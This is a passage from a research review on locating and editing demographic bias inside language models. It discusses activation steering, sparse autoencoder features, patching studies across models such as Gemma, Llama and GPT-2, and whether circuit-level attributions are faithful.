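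This doesn't refute the result for Gemma, because Nguyen and Tan used a linear subspace and measured accuracy on held-out pairs. But the linear restriction is now an assumption that needs defending. Choosing 500 dimensions out of 2,048 means setting about 774,000 independent numbers, and the admissions search had 2,000 training pairs. Running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights would help show how much of the accuracy comes from the search itself.

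### Moving activations to a neutral point

Instead of training a search, one can compute a direction from averages. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran synthetic prompts through each model and averaged the activations for each group at every layer. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each number by its usual variation, and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a vector u for race and another for gender.

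They then used affine concept editing, a technique from Marshall and colleagues, to change each activation v:

v′ = v − (u · v − b)u.

The number b lies midway between the two groups' average positions along u. The edit moves every activation to this midpoint, whichever group the text suggests. For the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.8, 0.6) from the discussion of erasure, u · v is 2.2. If the groups average 1 and 2 along this direction, b is 1.5 and the edited activation is (1.44, 0.58). Erasing the direction gave (0.24, −0.32), which is much further from the original. The smaller change mattered because, in preliminary tests, erasing the direction left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

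Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on a bias that instructions had failed to control. Models screened real résumés for IT jobs, and every prompt warned them against discrimination. With a simple prompt, the difference in interview rates between Black and White candidates stayed below 2 percentage points in four open models. They then added a company's name, its locations and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

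Nobody outside the companies could edit the closed models, so Karvonen and Marks applied the method to the four open ones: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3. Gaps typically fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when a résumé had no name and suggested race only by listing an alumni network at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. Because the direction came from a separate set of synthetic prompts, this result suggests that names and colleges affect the decision partly through the same direction.

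Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to check whether the edit damaged the models. Scores fell by 0.10 points for Mistral and 0.48 for Gemma-2, but by 1.11 for the larger Gemma-3 and 3.71 for the smaller one. With the simple prompt, average acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. With the realistic prompt, the smaller Gemma-3's rate rose 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But raising one half of the candidates by 11 points would lift the average by only 5.5 points, and closing an equally large gender gap as well would bring the total to at most 11. The rise was larger than that, so the edit probably made this model more lenient in general.

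Karvonen and Marks changed only one direction for race and one for gender, far fewer than the 500 dimensions in the Gemma study, and their edit transferred much better. The studies differ in too many ways to say why with confidence. Nguyen and Tan used smaller models and trained on one kind of decision at one position, while Karvonen and Marks averaged over all positions in the text. They also edited every position in every layer at once, so their results indicate that the bias depends on these directions somewhere in the network, but not in which layer. Moving activations equally far along unrelated directions would test whether the effect is specific to race and gender.

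### Sparse features

Both methods start with a concept that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions from a model's activations without any labels, and the researcher works out afterwards what each one responds to. It writes an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a learned direction, or feature, and each f measures how active that feature is on this input. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the part the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training rewards a small ε and penalises the total activity of the features, so that only a few are active at once. Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small research model, and gave them 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. People rated these features as significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

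Marks and colleagues then built a classifier with a severe gender bias. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, using a training set in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time, which shows that it had mostly learned to detect gender.

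They used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the classifier's accuracy and found 67 that mattered. They read the texts that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero.

| Classifier | Matches profession (%) | Matches gender (%) | Accuracy for the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
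| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

On balanced data, a gender match of 50% means that the answers are independent of gender. Using neurons did not bring the match close to 50%, even though Marks and colleagues gave this approach an unfair advantage by using the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender.

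The experiment shows that this classifier used the 55 features as a group, but not that the features themselves contain a stereotype. It is normal for a language model to have a feature that responds to female-associated language. The link from "female" to "nurse" was in the classifier's weights, and the classifier had learned it from deliberately one-sided data. A bias that a model learns from ordinary text may be less concentrated and harder to remove.

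Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on larger models. They chose features by fitting a regression that predicts the profession label from feature activations, without estimating causal effects, then removed the gender-related features among those with the largest weights. On Pythia-70M, the edited classifier matched the profession 90.5% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the original method. On Gemma-2-2B, accuracy without retraining was only 77.5% and 72.8% respectively, and the original method's accuracy for the worst group was 43.7%. After retraining, both methods exceeded 94%. Removing the features made the answers almost independent of gender, but it also made the classifier worse at recognising professions.

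### Choosing features by correlation or by effect

Feature edits are harder to keep specific when they target a model's own answers rather than a purpose-built classifier. *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus et al., Anthropic, October 2024) tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has since replaced, by strengthening or weakening one feature at a time and measuring social bias on multiple-choice questions. Moderate changes shifted the bias without much loss of ability, and strengthening a feature related to neutrality reduced bias in all nine categories measured. But the effects often spread beyond the target. Strengthening a feature that appeared to concern awareness of gender bias also increased age bias. The texts that activate a feature therefore did not reliably predict what changing it would do.

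Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared two ways of ranking features in Gemma-2-9B: by how strongly their activity correlated with a demographic label, and by a gradient estimate of how much they affected the answer. For each ranking, they set the top 100 features per layer to zero.

The model received lists of eight names or professions and assigned a label to each. Matching names with a race or gender is legitimate here, so the edit should preserve accuracy on names. The race or gender the model assigned to professions such as "engineer" or "nurse" measured stereotyping. The bias metric was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's labels and a reference distribution, which is 0 when the two match and grows as they differ. The reference was an even split for race and gender, and American labour statistics for education. The table gives relative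 changes in this metric, so negative numbers mean less bias.

| Task used to choose the features | Bias measured in professions | Chosen by estimated effect | Chosen by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | Race | −34.2% | +23.6% |
| Race of professions | Race | −23.1% | +11.1% |
| Gender of names | Gender | −6.1% | −4.4% |
| Gender of professions | Gender | −3.5% | +0.6% |
| Education of professions | Education | +75.5% | −30.7% |

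For race, choosing features by their effect clearly worked better than choosing them by correlation. In the best case, accuracy in recognising the race of names fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. Removing the features that correlated with race in professions lowered that accuracy to 81.1% and made the stereotyping worse. As with probes, a feature's close correlation with race was a poor predictor of its effect.

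The results for gender look stronger in relative terms than they are. The best edit lowered the metric only from 0.686 to 0.644, so the model still sorted professions heavily by gender.

For education, choosing features by correlation worked better. Removing the features with the largest estimated effects made the model answer "bachelor" for almost everything. Teachers went from 75% bachelor's and 25% master's to 100% bachelor's. Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse, because the model appears to fall back on the most common answer once it loses the information that distinguishes the professions. Removing the correlated features spread the answers out, with teachers at 12% high school, 38% bachelor's and 50% master's.

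The spread-out answers score better on the metric, but it's doubtful that they are better. Each profession appeared only eight times, so the 12% comes from one prompt in which the model gave a teacher no degree. An edit that merely made the labels more random could also reduce the divergence. The education result is a good reason not to assume that estimated effects always give the better edit, but it's weaker evidence that the correlated features cause educational bias.

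Shan and Mueller ran several further checks, with mixed results:

- **Fluency.** Removing features chosen by effect raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected another model finds the text, by 30% on average. For features chosen by correlation the increase was 4%. In the best case for race it was only 3.4%.
- **Another task.** In sentences where a pronoun conflicts with the stereotype for a job, removing features chosen by effect raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. Features chosen by correlation raised it to 78.6%. The similarity suggests that the choice of features mattered little here, and removing random features would show whether it mattered at all.
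- **Another format.** When the prompt asked for the label before the name or profession, every edit of race features increased racial bias and reduced accuracy on names.

The last result resembles the failure of Gemma's race subspace on bullet points. In both studies, a small change in layout turned a successful edit into a harmful one. Shan and Mueller conclude that bias depends on mechanisms specific to a task, but features tied to the layout of the answer would also explain their data. Many of the features with the largest effects responded to dates, technical terms or program code. Shan and Mueller interpret these features as signs of formal language that the model associates with competence and, through competence, with particular groups. But the task required a rigidly formatted list, and some of the features may only help the model produce one.

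### Different autoencoders, different features

Even a feature with a well-tested effect may not be a natural part of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same activations. The larger ones contained features for information that the smaller ones had missed, as well as features that could be split further. One that responded to Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Similarly, a "female nurse" feature in a large autoencoder might correspond to separate "female" and "nurse" features in a smaller one. Whether the stereotype appears to sit in one feature or in the connection between two would then depend on the autoencoder size the researcher chose.

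Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task. This is reasonable when the aim is to repair a model, because researchers can test whether an edit reduces the bias. It is less satisfactory for attribution, because a claim that feature 4,017 causes a bias is meaningful only if it specifies the autoencoder, and someone using another autoencoder could truthfully name different features.

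How an autoencoder is trained matters as well as its size. *Decoding Dark Matter (2024)* repeated the professor and nurse experiment with an autoencoder specialised for the subject, and found additional features that affected the classifier. The general-purpose autoencoder had left their contribution in the error term, ε. In the original experiment, this term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. If part of a bias passes through ε, the model would still be biased after researchers removed every feature they had found.

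## Do component-level studies of bias agree on where it lies?

Studies since 2020 have placed bias in almost every part of the network. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, found that the neurons with the largest effects on gender bias in GPT-2 small were in the first two layers. In the same model, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, found that the most important connections were in layers 2 to 6. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, changed the gender of fictional patients by altering one block in the middle of a larger model. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced a skew in moral judgement to middle and late layers.

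Other results point to the later layers. *Attention Speaks Volumes* (Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran, 2025) locates social bias in roughly the last third of the layers. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) finds it mostly in the last two layers of Llama 3.1. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) finds that late attention heads pass on gender information in search models. But *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) tested a published method for finding biased heads, and the heads the method identified did not cluster in late layers. Removing them did not reduce the bias.

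These studies used different prompts, metrics and kinds of component, so the locations they report conflict less than they seem to. The table also includes a 2023 study of GPT-2 small by Chintam and colleagues, *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*. Layer numbers follow each paper's own numbering, and some papers count from 0.

| Study | Models | Bias | Method | Location | Controls | Effect on other abilities |
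|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeoung and Diesner | GPT-2 small, BERT | Gender and jobs | Patching before and after debiasing | Neurons in the first two layers; heads that vary | Several retrained versions | No component edited |
| Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Gender | Three ways of locating components, then fine-tuning | Attention heads | Agreement between methods | Less damage than fine-tuning the whole model |
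| Chandna and colleagues | GPT-2 small and large, Llama-2 | Nationality; gender and jobs | Attribution patching of connections | Layers 2–6 in GPT-2 small; 0–11 and 30–31 in Llama-2 | Rewording; unrelated fine-tuning | Losses of up to 23% on two language tasks |
| Ahsan and colleagues | OLMo-7B-Instruct | Gender and race of patients | Patching with amplified activations | MLP block 18 for gender; layers 4 and 18–20 for race | Transfer to non-medical text | Fluency almost unchanged |
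| Raimondi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Judging harm as more intentional | Copying the residual stream from the pretrained model | Middle to late layers | Every layer in turn | Average loss of 0.2 to 1.5 points on four tests |
| Adiga and colleagues | GPT-J, GPT-2 XL, Llama-2, Llama-3 | Choosing between two people on thin evidence | Reducing attention to the favoured person | Last third of layers | Random and low-ranked layers | Perplexity up 0.34% |
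| Chen and colleagues | Five search models | Ranking by gendered wording | Activation and path patching | Word vectors, then late heads | Three gender comparisons; ablation | Same heads also match search terms |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B, Olmo-3-7B | Seven social biases, four languages | Gradients, then zeroing neurons | Mostly the last layers | A second way of choosing neurons | Accuracy down 1.5 to 10.3 points |
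| Alam | Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Choosing between social groups | Ablating heads | No late concentration | Ten random sets; heads chosen for the opposite label | Up to 31% unusable answers with the selected heads removed |

### Changing the model or the wording

Jeoung and Diesner studied what debiasing does inside a network. They made one copy of GPT-2 small less biased by swapping gendered words in its training text, so that "her study" became "his study", and another by increasing dropout. They also trained versions to detect toxic comments. They then repeated Vig and colleagues' experiment on attention heads. The heads with the largest effects were in layer 0 of the original model, layers 1 and 5 of the copy trained on swapped words, and layer 10 of a version trained on toxic comments.

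This doesn't necessarily mean the bias moved. On occupation prompts, the average total effect was 2.87 in the original model and 0.12 in the toxic-comment version. If the effect shrank as much on the prompts used to test heads, there was little left to attribute, and chance could have decided which heads ranked highest. The result for the original model is more puzzling, because Vig and colleagues built up a group of heads in the same model, starting with heads in layers 4 and 5.

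Chandna and colleagues studied stability, looking at the connections between components, which they call edges. Their prompts included "Afghan people are so", with 224 nationalities, and "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded", with 320 occupations. The source prompts replaced the nationality with "Emirati" and the occupation with "broadcaster", which the models treated as roughly neutral. The metric was the total probability of positive words, or of male words, among the ten most likely next words. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each edge contributed to that total.

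They conclude that a few layers and connections encode the bias, but they list 14 of Llama-2's 32 layers. To lower the metric by 90%, they had to remove about 40% of the top connections in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 large. Part of that drop could come from general damage to the model, which could be checked by removing the same number of random connections.

Putting "As expected," before "Afghan people are so" hardly changes the meaning, but the most important connections for the two prompts barely overlapped. The gender prompts "did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "did a miracle, and everyone praised" shared many connections despite their opposite meanings. Their identical grammatical structure could explain this overlap just as well as a shared stereotype could. Nationality and gender had almost no important connections in common.

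Chandna and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which was unrelated to the test prompts. The bias stayed the same, but the important connections changed. Some of that change may come from estimation error, which can reorder connections with similar scores. Ranking the connections separately on two halves of the prompts, in one unchanged model, would show how much overlap to expect. Until someone does this, it is safest to apply a list of connections only to the exact version of the model it came from.

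Finally, they took the top 400 connections in GPT-2 small, 1,000 in GPT-2 large and 3,000 in Llama-2, and replaced their activations with those from the neutral prompt. They then tested whether the models could still judge if a sentence was grammatical and find the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

| Model | Prompt | Change in bias | Grammar | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
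| GPT-2 small | Nationality | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 small | Gender, "scolded" | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| GPT-2 large | Nationality | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 large | Nationality, "As expected," | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Llama-2 | Nationality, "As expected," | −35.4% | −0.01% | +0.01% |
| Llama-2 | Gender, "scolded" | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |

Connections that handle nationality words probably also help a model recognise names, so some loss in performance is unsurprising. But the loss varies widely, and in one case Llama-2's measured bias fell by a third with no visible loss in performance. In GPT-2 large, two extra words made the difference between an edit that increased the bias and one that removed most of it.

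### The gender and race of patients

Ahsan and colleagues asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease. They ran ten prompts 100 times each for every disease. The patient was a woman in 98% of the descriptions for sarcoidosis and 94% for multiple sclerosis. In American studies, the figures for real patients are about 64% and 76%.

They then ran the model on "The patient is Male" and copied the MLP output at "Male" into the description prompt, at one layer and one token at a time. They scored each patch by

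(p′ − p) / (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the patient's stated gender will be "Male" before the patch and p′ is the probability after it. Averaged over six diseases, the score was highest at layer 18, on the last token of the disease's name.

Copying the activation at that point without scaling it did not change the patients in the descriptions to men. When Ahsan and colleagues multiplied the copied activation by 2 or more, all 1,000 descriptions were of men. The text stayed about as fluent as before, and in their example the rest of the medical history hardly changed.

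The plain copy replaced everything that block 18 had written at that token, including anything that made the patient female. The patients stayed female, so the block's output there can't have been the only cause. Doubling the copied activation did set the gender, which is evidence that the activation is sufficient, though at a strength that the source prompt did not produce. One plain copy, from a prompt about preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, did work, raising the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96%.

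The effect also carried over to text unrelated to medicine. Ahsan and colleagues took the activation at "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer, multiplied it by 5, and copied it into sentences such as "The nurse was fired because". The model switched from female to male wording in 25 of 26 sentences. This suggests that the model represents gender similarly for diseases and for jobs, though it doesn't show that the two stereotypes have the same origin.

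Race was harder to change than gender. The model made 69% of sarcoidosis patients Black and 74% of hepatitis B patients Asian. Patches at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20 had some effect, but no single-layer patch shifted race as far as the layer 18 patch had shifted gender, even with amplification. Patching 11 layers at once (a layer and the five on either side of it) worked best. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that information about race is more dispersed. Another possibility is that a single word such as "Black", which has many other meanings, is a poorer source of information about race than "Male" is about gender.

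They also used patching to assign a gender or race to patients whose hospital notes mentioned neither, then asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. With race patched in, OLMo answered yes 8.25 percentage points more often for Black patients than for White ones. When the prompt stated the race instead, the gap was 4.3 points. The two gaps need not match, because an amplified activation may affect the model more strongly than a word does. The patched result also varied considerably between prompts.

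### A bias from fine-tuning

People tend to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful but not if it is helpful, even when the person responsible cared equally little about both. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect. Raimondi and colleagues gave models 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one, and asked them to rate intention from 0 to 10. They measured the bias as the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

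Before fine-tuning, the gap was 0.24 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.06 in Mistral-7B and 0.51 in Gemma-2-9B. In the fine-tuned versions it was 1.60, 1.67 and 3.83. Twenty-two people who rated 20 of the scenarios had a gap of 3.15. The pretrained and fine-tuned versions have the same architecture, so Raimondi and colleagues could copy activations from one to the other. They gave both versions the same scenario, replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream at one layer with the pretrained model's, and let the later layers run. At the layer where this reduced the gap most, it fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma.

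Copying the whole residual stream at layer 11 carries over the output of every layer up to that point, although they describe it as patching a single critical layer. The result is a hybrid with pretrained layers up to layer 11 and fine-tuned layers after it, so the cause could be anywhere up to layer 11. To isolate one layer, they would have to copy only what that layer adds, or transplant its weights as Sun and colleagues did for instruction following.

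Scores on general tests support this reading, at least for Mistral. On MMLU, the fine-tuned model scored 53.4%, the pretrained one 59.5% and the hybrid 59.3%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the scores were 55.9%, 42.6% and 46.1%, in the same order. The hybrid had therefore lost much of what fine-tuning had changed, both the harm to MMLU and the improvement on TruthfulQA. Its average score fell only slightly because its gain on MMLU offset its drop on TruthfulQA. Llama kept nearly all of its improvement on TruthfulQA, so its later layers must account for some effects of fine-tuning.

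The experiment still narrows down the cause. In Llama, a swap at layer 11 nearly closed the gap, even though about two thirds of the network kept its fine-tuned weights. Those later weights therefore don't produce the bias without something that fine-tuning changed in earlier layers. Raimondi and colleagues emphasise middle and late layers because the activations for harmful and helpful scenarios differ most there, but a difference in late layers can come from earlier ones.

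### Gender in search models

Chen and colleagues studied models that turn a search query and a document into vectors and multiply the vectors to score the match. They took 118 queries for which gender should not matter, used male, female and neutral versions of the documents, and looked for the components that made the scores differ.

Patching had an effect at the gendered words even before the first layer, and the paper concludes that the signal originates in the word vectors. But the documents differ only in those words, so the design guarantees this effect. The results from later in the network are more informative. In the six-layer DistilBERT models, path patching identified five heads in the last two layers, and the same five mattered for all three comparisons between versions. In a fifth model, MiniLM, smaller effects were spread over more heads.

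Replacing the heads' outputs with averages reduced the score differences, but not for the pairs where a neutral document differed most from a gendered one. In those cases the neutral word often appeared in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?". A document containing "partner" matches that query better than one containing "husband", whatever the model has learned about gender. The heads also attended more to query words when the document was relevant. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the heads as combining several signals, not as a dedicated gender circuit. Someone auditing only the scores could have mistaken this word matching for a gender preference.

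### One model, three locations

Three of the studies used fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so differences between models can explain little of their disagreement. Gamboa and colleagues found most bias neurons in the model's last two layers. The swap by Raimondi and colleagues pointed to the first third of the layers. Alam found that the heads associated with biased answers were slightly earlier than expected by chance. Their average layer was 13.7 (layers are numbered 0 to 31), compared with 15.5 for an even spread.

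The metrics explain part of the difference. Gamboa and colleagues asked the model to fill in blanks such as "___ are always too sensitive about things" and calculated how much each neuron raised the probability of "Women" over "Men". Neurons in the last layers affect those probabilities almost directly, so they are likely to rank high whatever the earlier layers do. Adiga and colleagues measured attention from the last token to the two people in a question. They first ranked layers by the difference in attention between the two, but reduced the bias more when they ranked layers by attention to the favoured person alone. The model may use those layers to retrieve any answer, biased or not.

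Where bias appears also depends on the kind of component studied. Vig and colleagues found it in early neurons and middle-layer heads of the same model. Chintam and colleagues compared three methods on the same model, bias and kind of component, and the methods identified substantially overlapping components. They also found that the result was sensitive to the dataset, which is consistent with what Chandna and colleagues found with "As expected,".

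Alam's result is harder to reconcile with earlier claims. He tested DiffHeads, a method in which a model is asked questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer is unfair if the model picks a group and fair if it declines. Heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones are then selected. Han and colleagues, who developed DiffHeads, reported that masking such heads reduced bias. Alam tried two interpretations of the method on each of two models, using 80 questions. In three of the four tests, slightly more answers became unfair than became fair. In the fourth, unfairness seemed to fall by 12.7 points, but 31% of the answers had become impossible to classify.

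Alam also removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers of each model. In Qwen, the share of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100% across the usable sets, compared with 76% before any removal. A study with only one random set could therefore have made the chosen heads look either helpful or harmful. The experiment could detect an effect, because removing the heads that scored highly on *fair* answers turned 21 refusals into choices and no choices into refusals. The main reservation is that Alam selected heads with 60 questions, where the original study used 2,516, and ran compressed versions of the models.

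Alam's scores also depended on the prompt. When he asked for long or short answers to the same questions, the choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in the score across all the answers. Length explained only 1% among the short answers, although the scores had earlier shown a correlation of −0.95 with answer length across heads in Qwen. The ranking may therefore reflect the form of the request more than any stereotype.

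Studies also disagree on whether debiasing must damage other abilities. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) reports that zeroing up to 40 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B preserved 99.49% of its performance on general tests, and concludes that bias and ability depend on separable circuits. The edits by Gamboa and colleagues, however, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 53.5% to 43.2%. The *Fairness Pruning* edit also did not reliably reduce bias, because some of the chosen neurons pushed towards the stereotype and others against it. Its result is therefore weak evidence that an edit that did reduce bias would preserve other abilities.

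Studies repeatedly find that some components increase bias while others reduce it. Vig and colleagues found heads that partly cancelled each other, and removing connections in GPT-2 large sometimes increased the bias. Another common finding is that components involved in bias also have legitimate uses, such as matching search terms or finding names. The studies agree much less on which components are involved. Gamboa and colleagues selected 500 neurons for each language and found that any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of them. Chance would give an overlap of about 0.1%, because there are hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from. The extra overlap could reflect a shared part of the bias or just the fill-in-the-blank task.

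### Does a successful edit show where the bias was?

Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned only the heads they had located in GPT-2 small. Gender bias fell, and the model's general ability declined less than when they fine-tuned the whole model. This doesn't show that the bias was in those heads, because training can change what a component does. In toy model A, part 1 writes the penalty and part 2 writes nothing, yet training part 2 to write +n would remove the penalty completely.

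Research on factual knowledge has found a mismatch between where tests locate a fact and where edits can change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) first located facts in GPT-J by adding noise to the input and restoring one layer's activation at a time. They then rewrote facts by editing the MLP weights at different layers. How strongly a layer had helped to restore a fact did not predict how well an edit there would work, and they could change facts at layers the first test had not singled out.

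One reply is that the two tests measure different things. Restoring an activation tests where the model carries a fact it already has, while an edit inserts a new one, and a strong enough change anywhere along the route can override what came before. Hase and colleagues tried several other editing tasks to make the two tests more alike. In one of them, the location helped predict whether an edit would succeed, but the layer they edited predicted it far better. Their result therefore doesn't refute the original locations, but it does mean that successful edits there can't be used as evidence for them.

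Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the inference more directly in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. Earlier work had selected attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness and made a model more truthful by editing them. Wang and Veitch adapted a training method to find the best possible edit for any chosen set of heads. Making these edits to randomly chosen heads could work as well as training the whole model. A successful edit at the selected heads was therefore little or no evidence that truthfulness was located there.

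The best reply is that an optimised edit can add almost anything, whereas ablation can only remove what a component was contributing. If removing a head reduces the bias and removing comparable heads does not, that is much better evidence of where the bias lies than a successful round of training. But the same location can still look like a good or a bad target depending on the edit. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, reduced a gender bias score in four models by removing a small subspace from the output of selected heads, which preserved language quality better than zeroing the heads.

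Adiga and colleagues found that scaling down attention in the three highest-ranked layers of GPT-J reduced bias more than doing so in random, middle or low-ranked layers. But they tuned the scaling for each question to bring the probabilities of the two possible answers, both people, as close together as possible. Reducing attention to the favoured answer where that attention is strongest should narrow the gap even if the model favours that answer for a good reason. Applying the same edit to questions where the text clearly supports one person could show whether these layers are tied to bias in particular.

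The way a study scores bias can also make a damaged model look fair. Gamboa and colleagues' metric gives a score of 0 both to a model that always recognises when there is too little information to answer and to one that picks between the two people at random. Zeroing neurons lowered Llama's score from 0.47 to 0.07, but general accuracy also fell by 10 points, so some of the improvement could come from more random answers.

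### Small and open models

Every model in the table has open weights, and none has more than 13 billion parameters. GPT-2 small, which has appeared in this research since 2020, has about 124 million. Researchers use these models partly because gradients and repeated runs take more compute in larger ones, and partly because they need access to the weights. Ahsan and colleagues took up a bias that others had reported in GPT-4, but had to study it in OLMo because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's weights. They confirmed that OLMo had a similar bias, but GPT-4 may produce it differently.

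Component-level tests of a closed model must be run by its developer or by someone the developer gives access. Anthropic ran such tests on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in 2024, but it measured the effects of changing chosen features and did not look for the components behind the model's existing bias.

Model size may change the bias itself. In fine-tuned Gemma 2 models, Raimondi and colleagues measured a Knobe gap of 3.08 with 2 billion parameters, 3.83 with 9 billion and 6.07 with 27 billion. Their patching results cover only the 9-billion version, so they don't show whether patching at a similar depth would close the much larger gap in the 27-billion version.

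## What evidence would justify attributing a bias to specific components?

Patching can show that a component affects a bias, but several incompatible accounts of the model may still fit the result. Researchers usually state such an account as a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they claim produces the behaviour. To test a circuit's faithfulness, they ablate everything outside it and check how closely the output matches the full model's, but more than one circuit can pass this test.

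### Counting the circuits in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to check every possible circuit, or part of the network. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. They ran each circuit on its own, and 85 of them got every answer right.

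They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. An interpretation counted as valid if the gates' values matched the neurons' activations at every step. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, picking two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that carried out the steps. They found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

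Some of these rivals differ so little that counting them overstates the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a similar network, and two of them disagree only on whether a certain neuron computes "A or B" or just copies A. In that network B is never 1 when A is 0, so "A or B" always equals A. But the two algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tested use different intermediate steps, so the ambiguity is not only a matter of labels.

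Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned up to four functions at once had fewer explanations per function, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks but also have far more components, so we can't tell from these results how many circuits would account for a bias in GPT-2. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear in large models should show why. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

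A study that presents a few attention heads as a model's gender circuit has therefore usually found one circuit that passes the tests, without showing that others would fail. Picking the smallest circuit doesn't solve this, because neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in these experiments.

### When changing one part at a time settles the matter

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example. Two parts of a network, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. In a hiring model, X = 1 could mean the applicant belongs to a penalised group, and an output of 1 could mean the penalty applies.

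With B set to 0, part A alone gives the right output for every input. Part B alone does too, and so do both together, so all three circuits are perfectly faithful. A and B are tied for smallest, and because they are interchangeable, no general preference for simple explanations favors either one.

Changing one part at a time distinguishes between the circuits. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. A circuit that contains only B still outputs 0, which rules it out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A. Only the circuit with both parts matches the network under each change.

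The method depends on choosing interventions that separate the candidates. Copying one part at a time revealed nothing about toy model C, for example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding the right interventions in a large network is an open problem. It recommends reporting every circuit that fits the evidence. In the hiring example, an accurate report based only on the faithfulness test would be that A, B or both trigger the penalty.

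### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Even the score of a single circuit can change with the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to change whole components, single connections or complete paths
- which replacement values to use
- which token positions to change
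- whether to destroy the behaviour in a normal run or restore it in an altered one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

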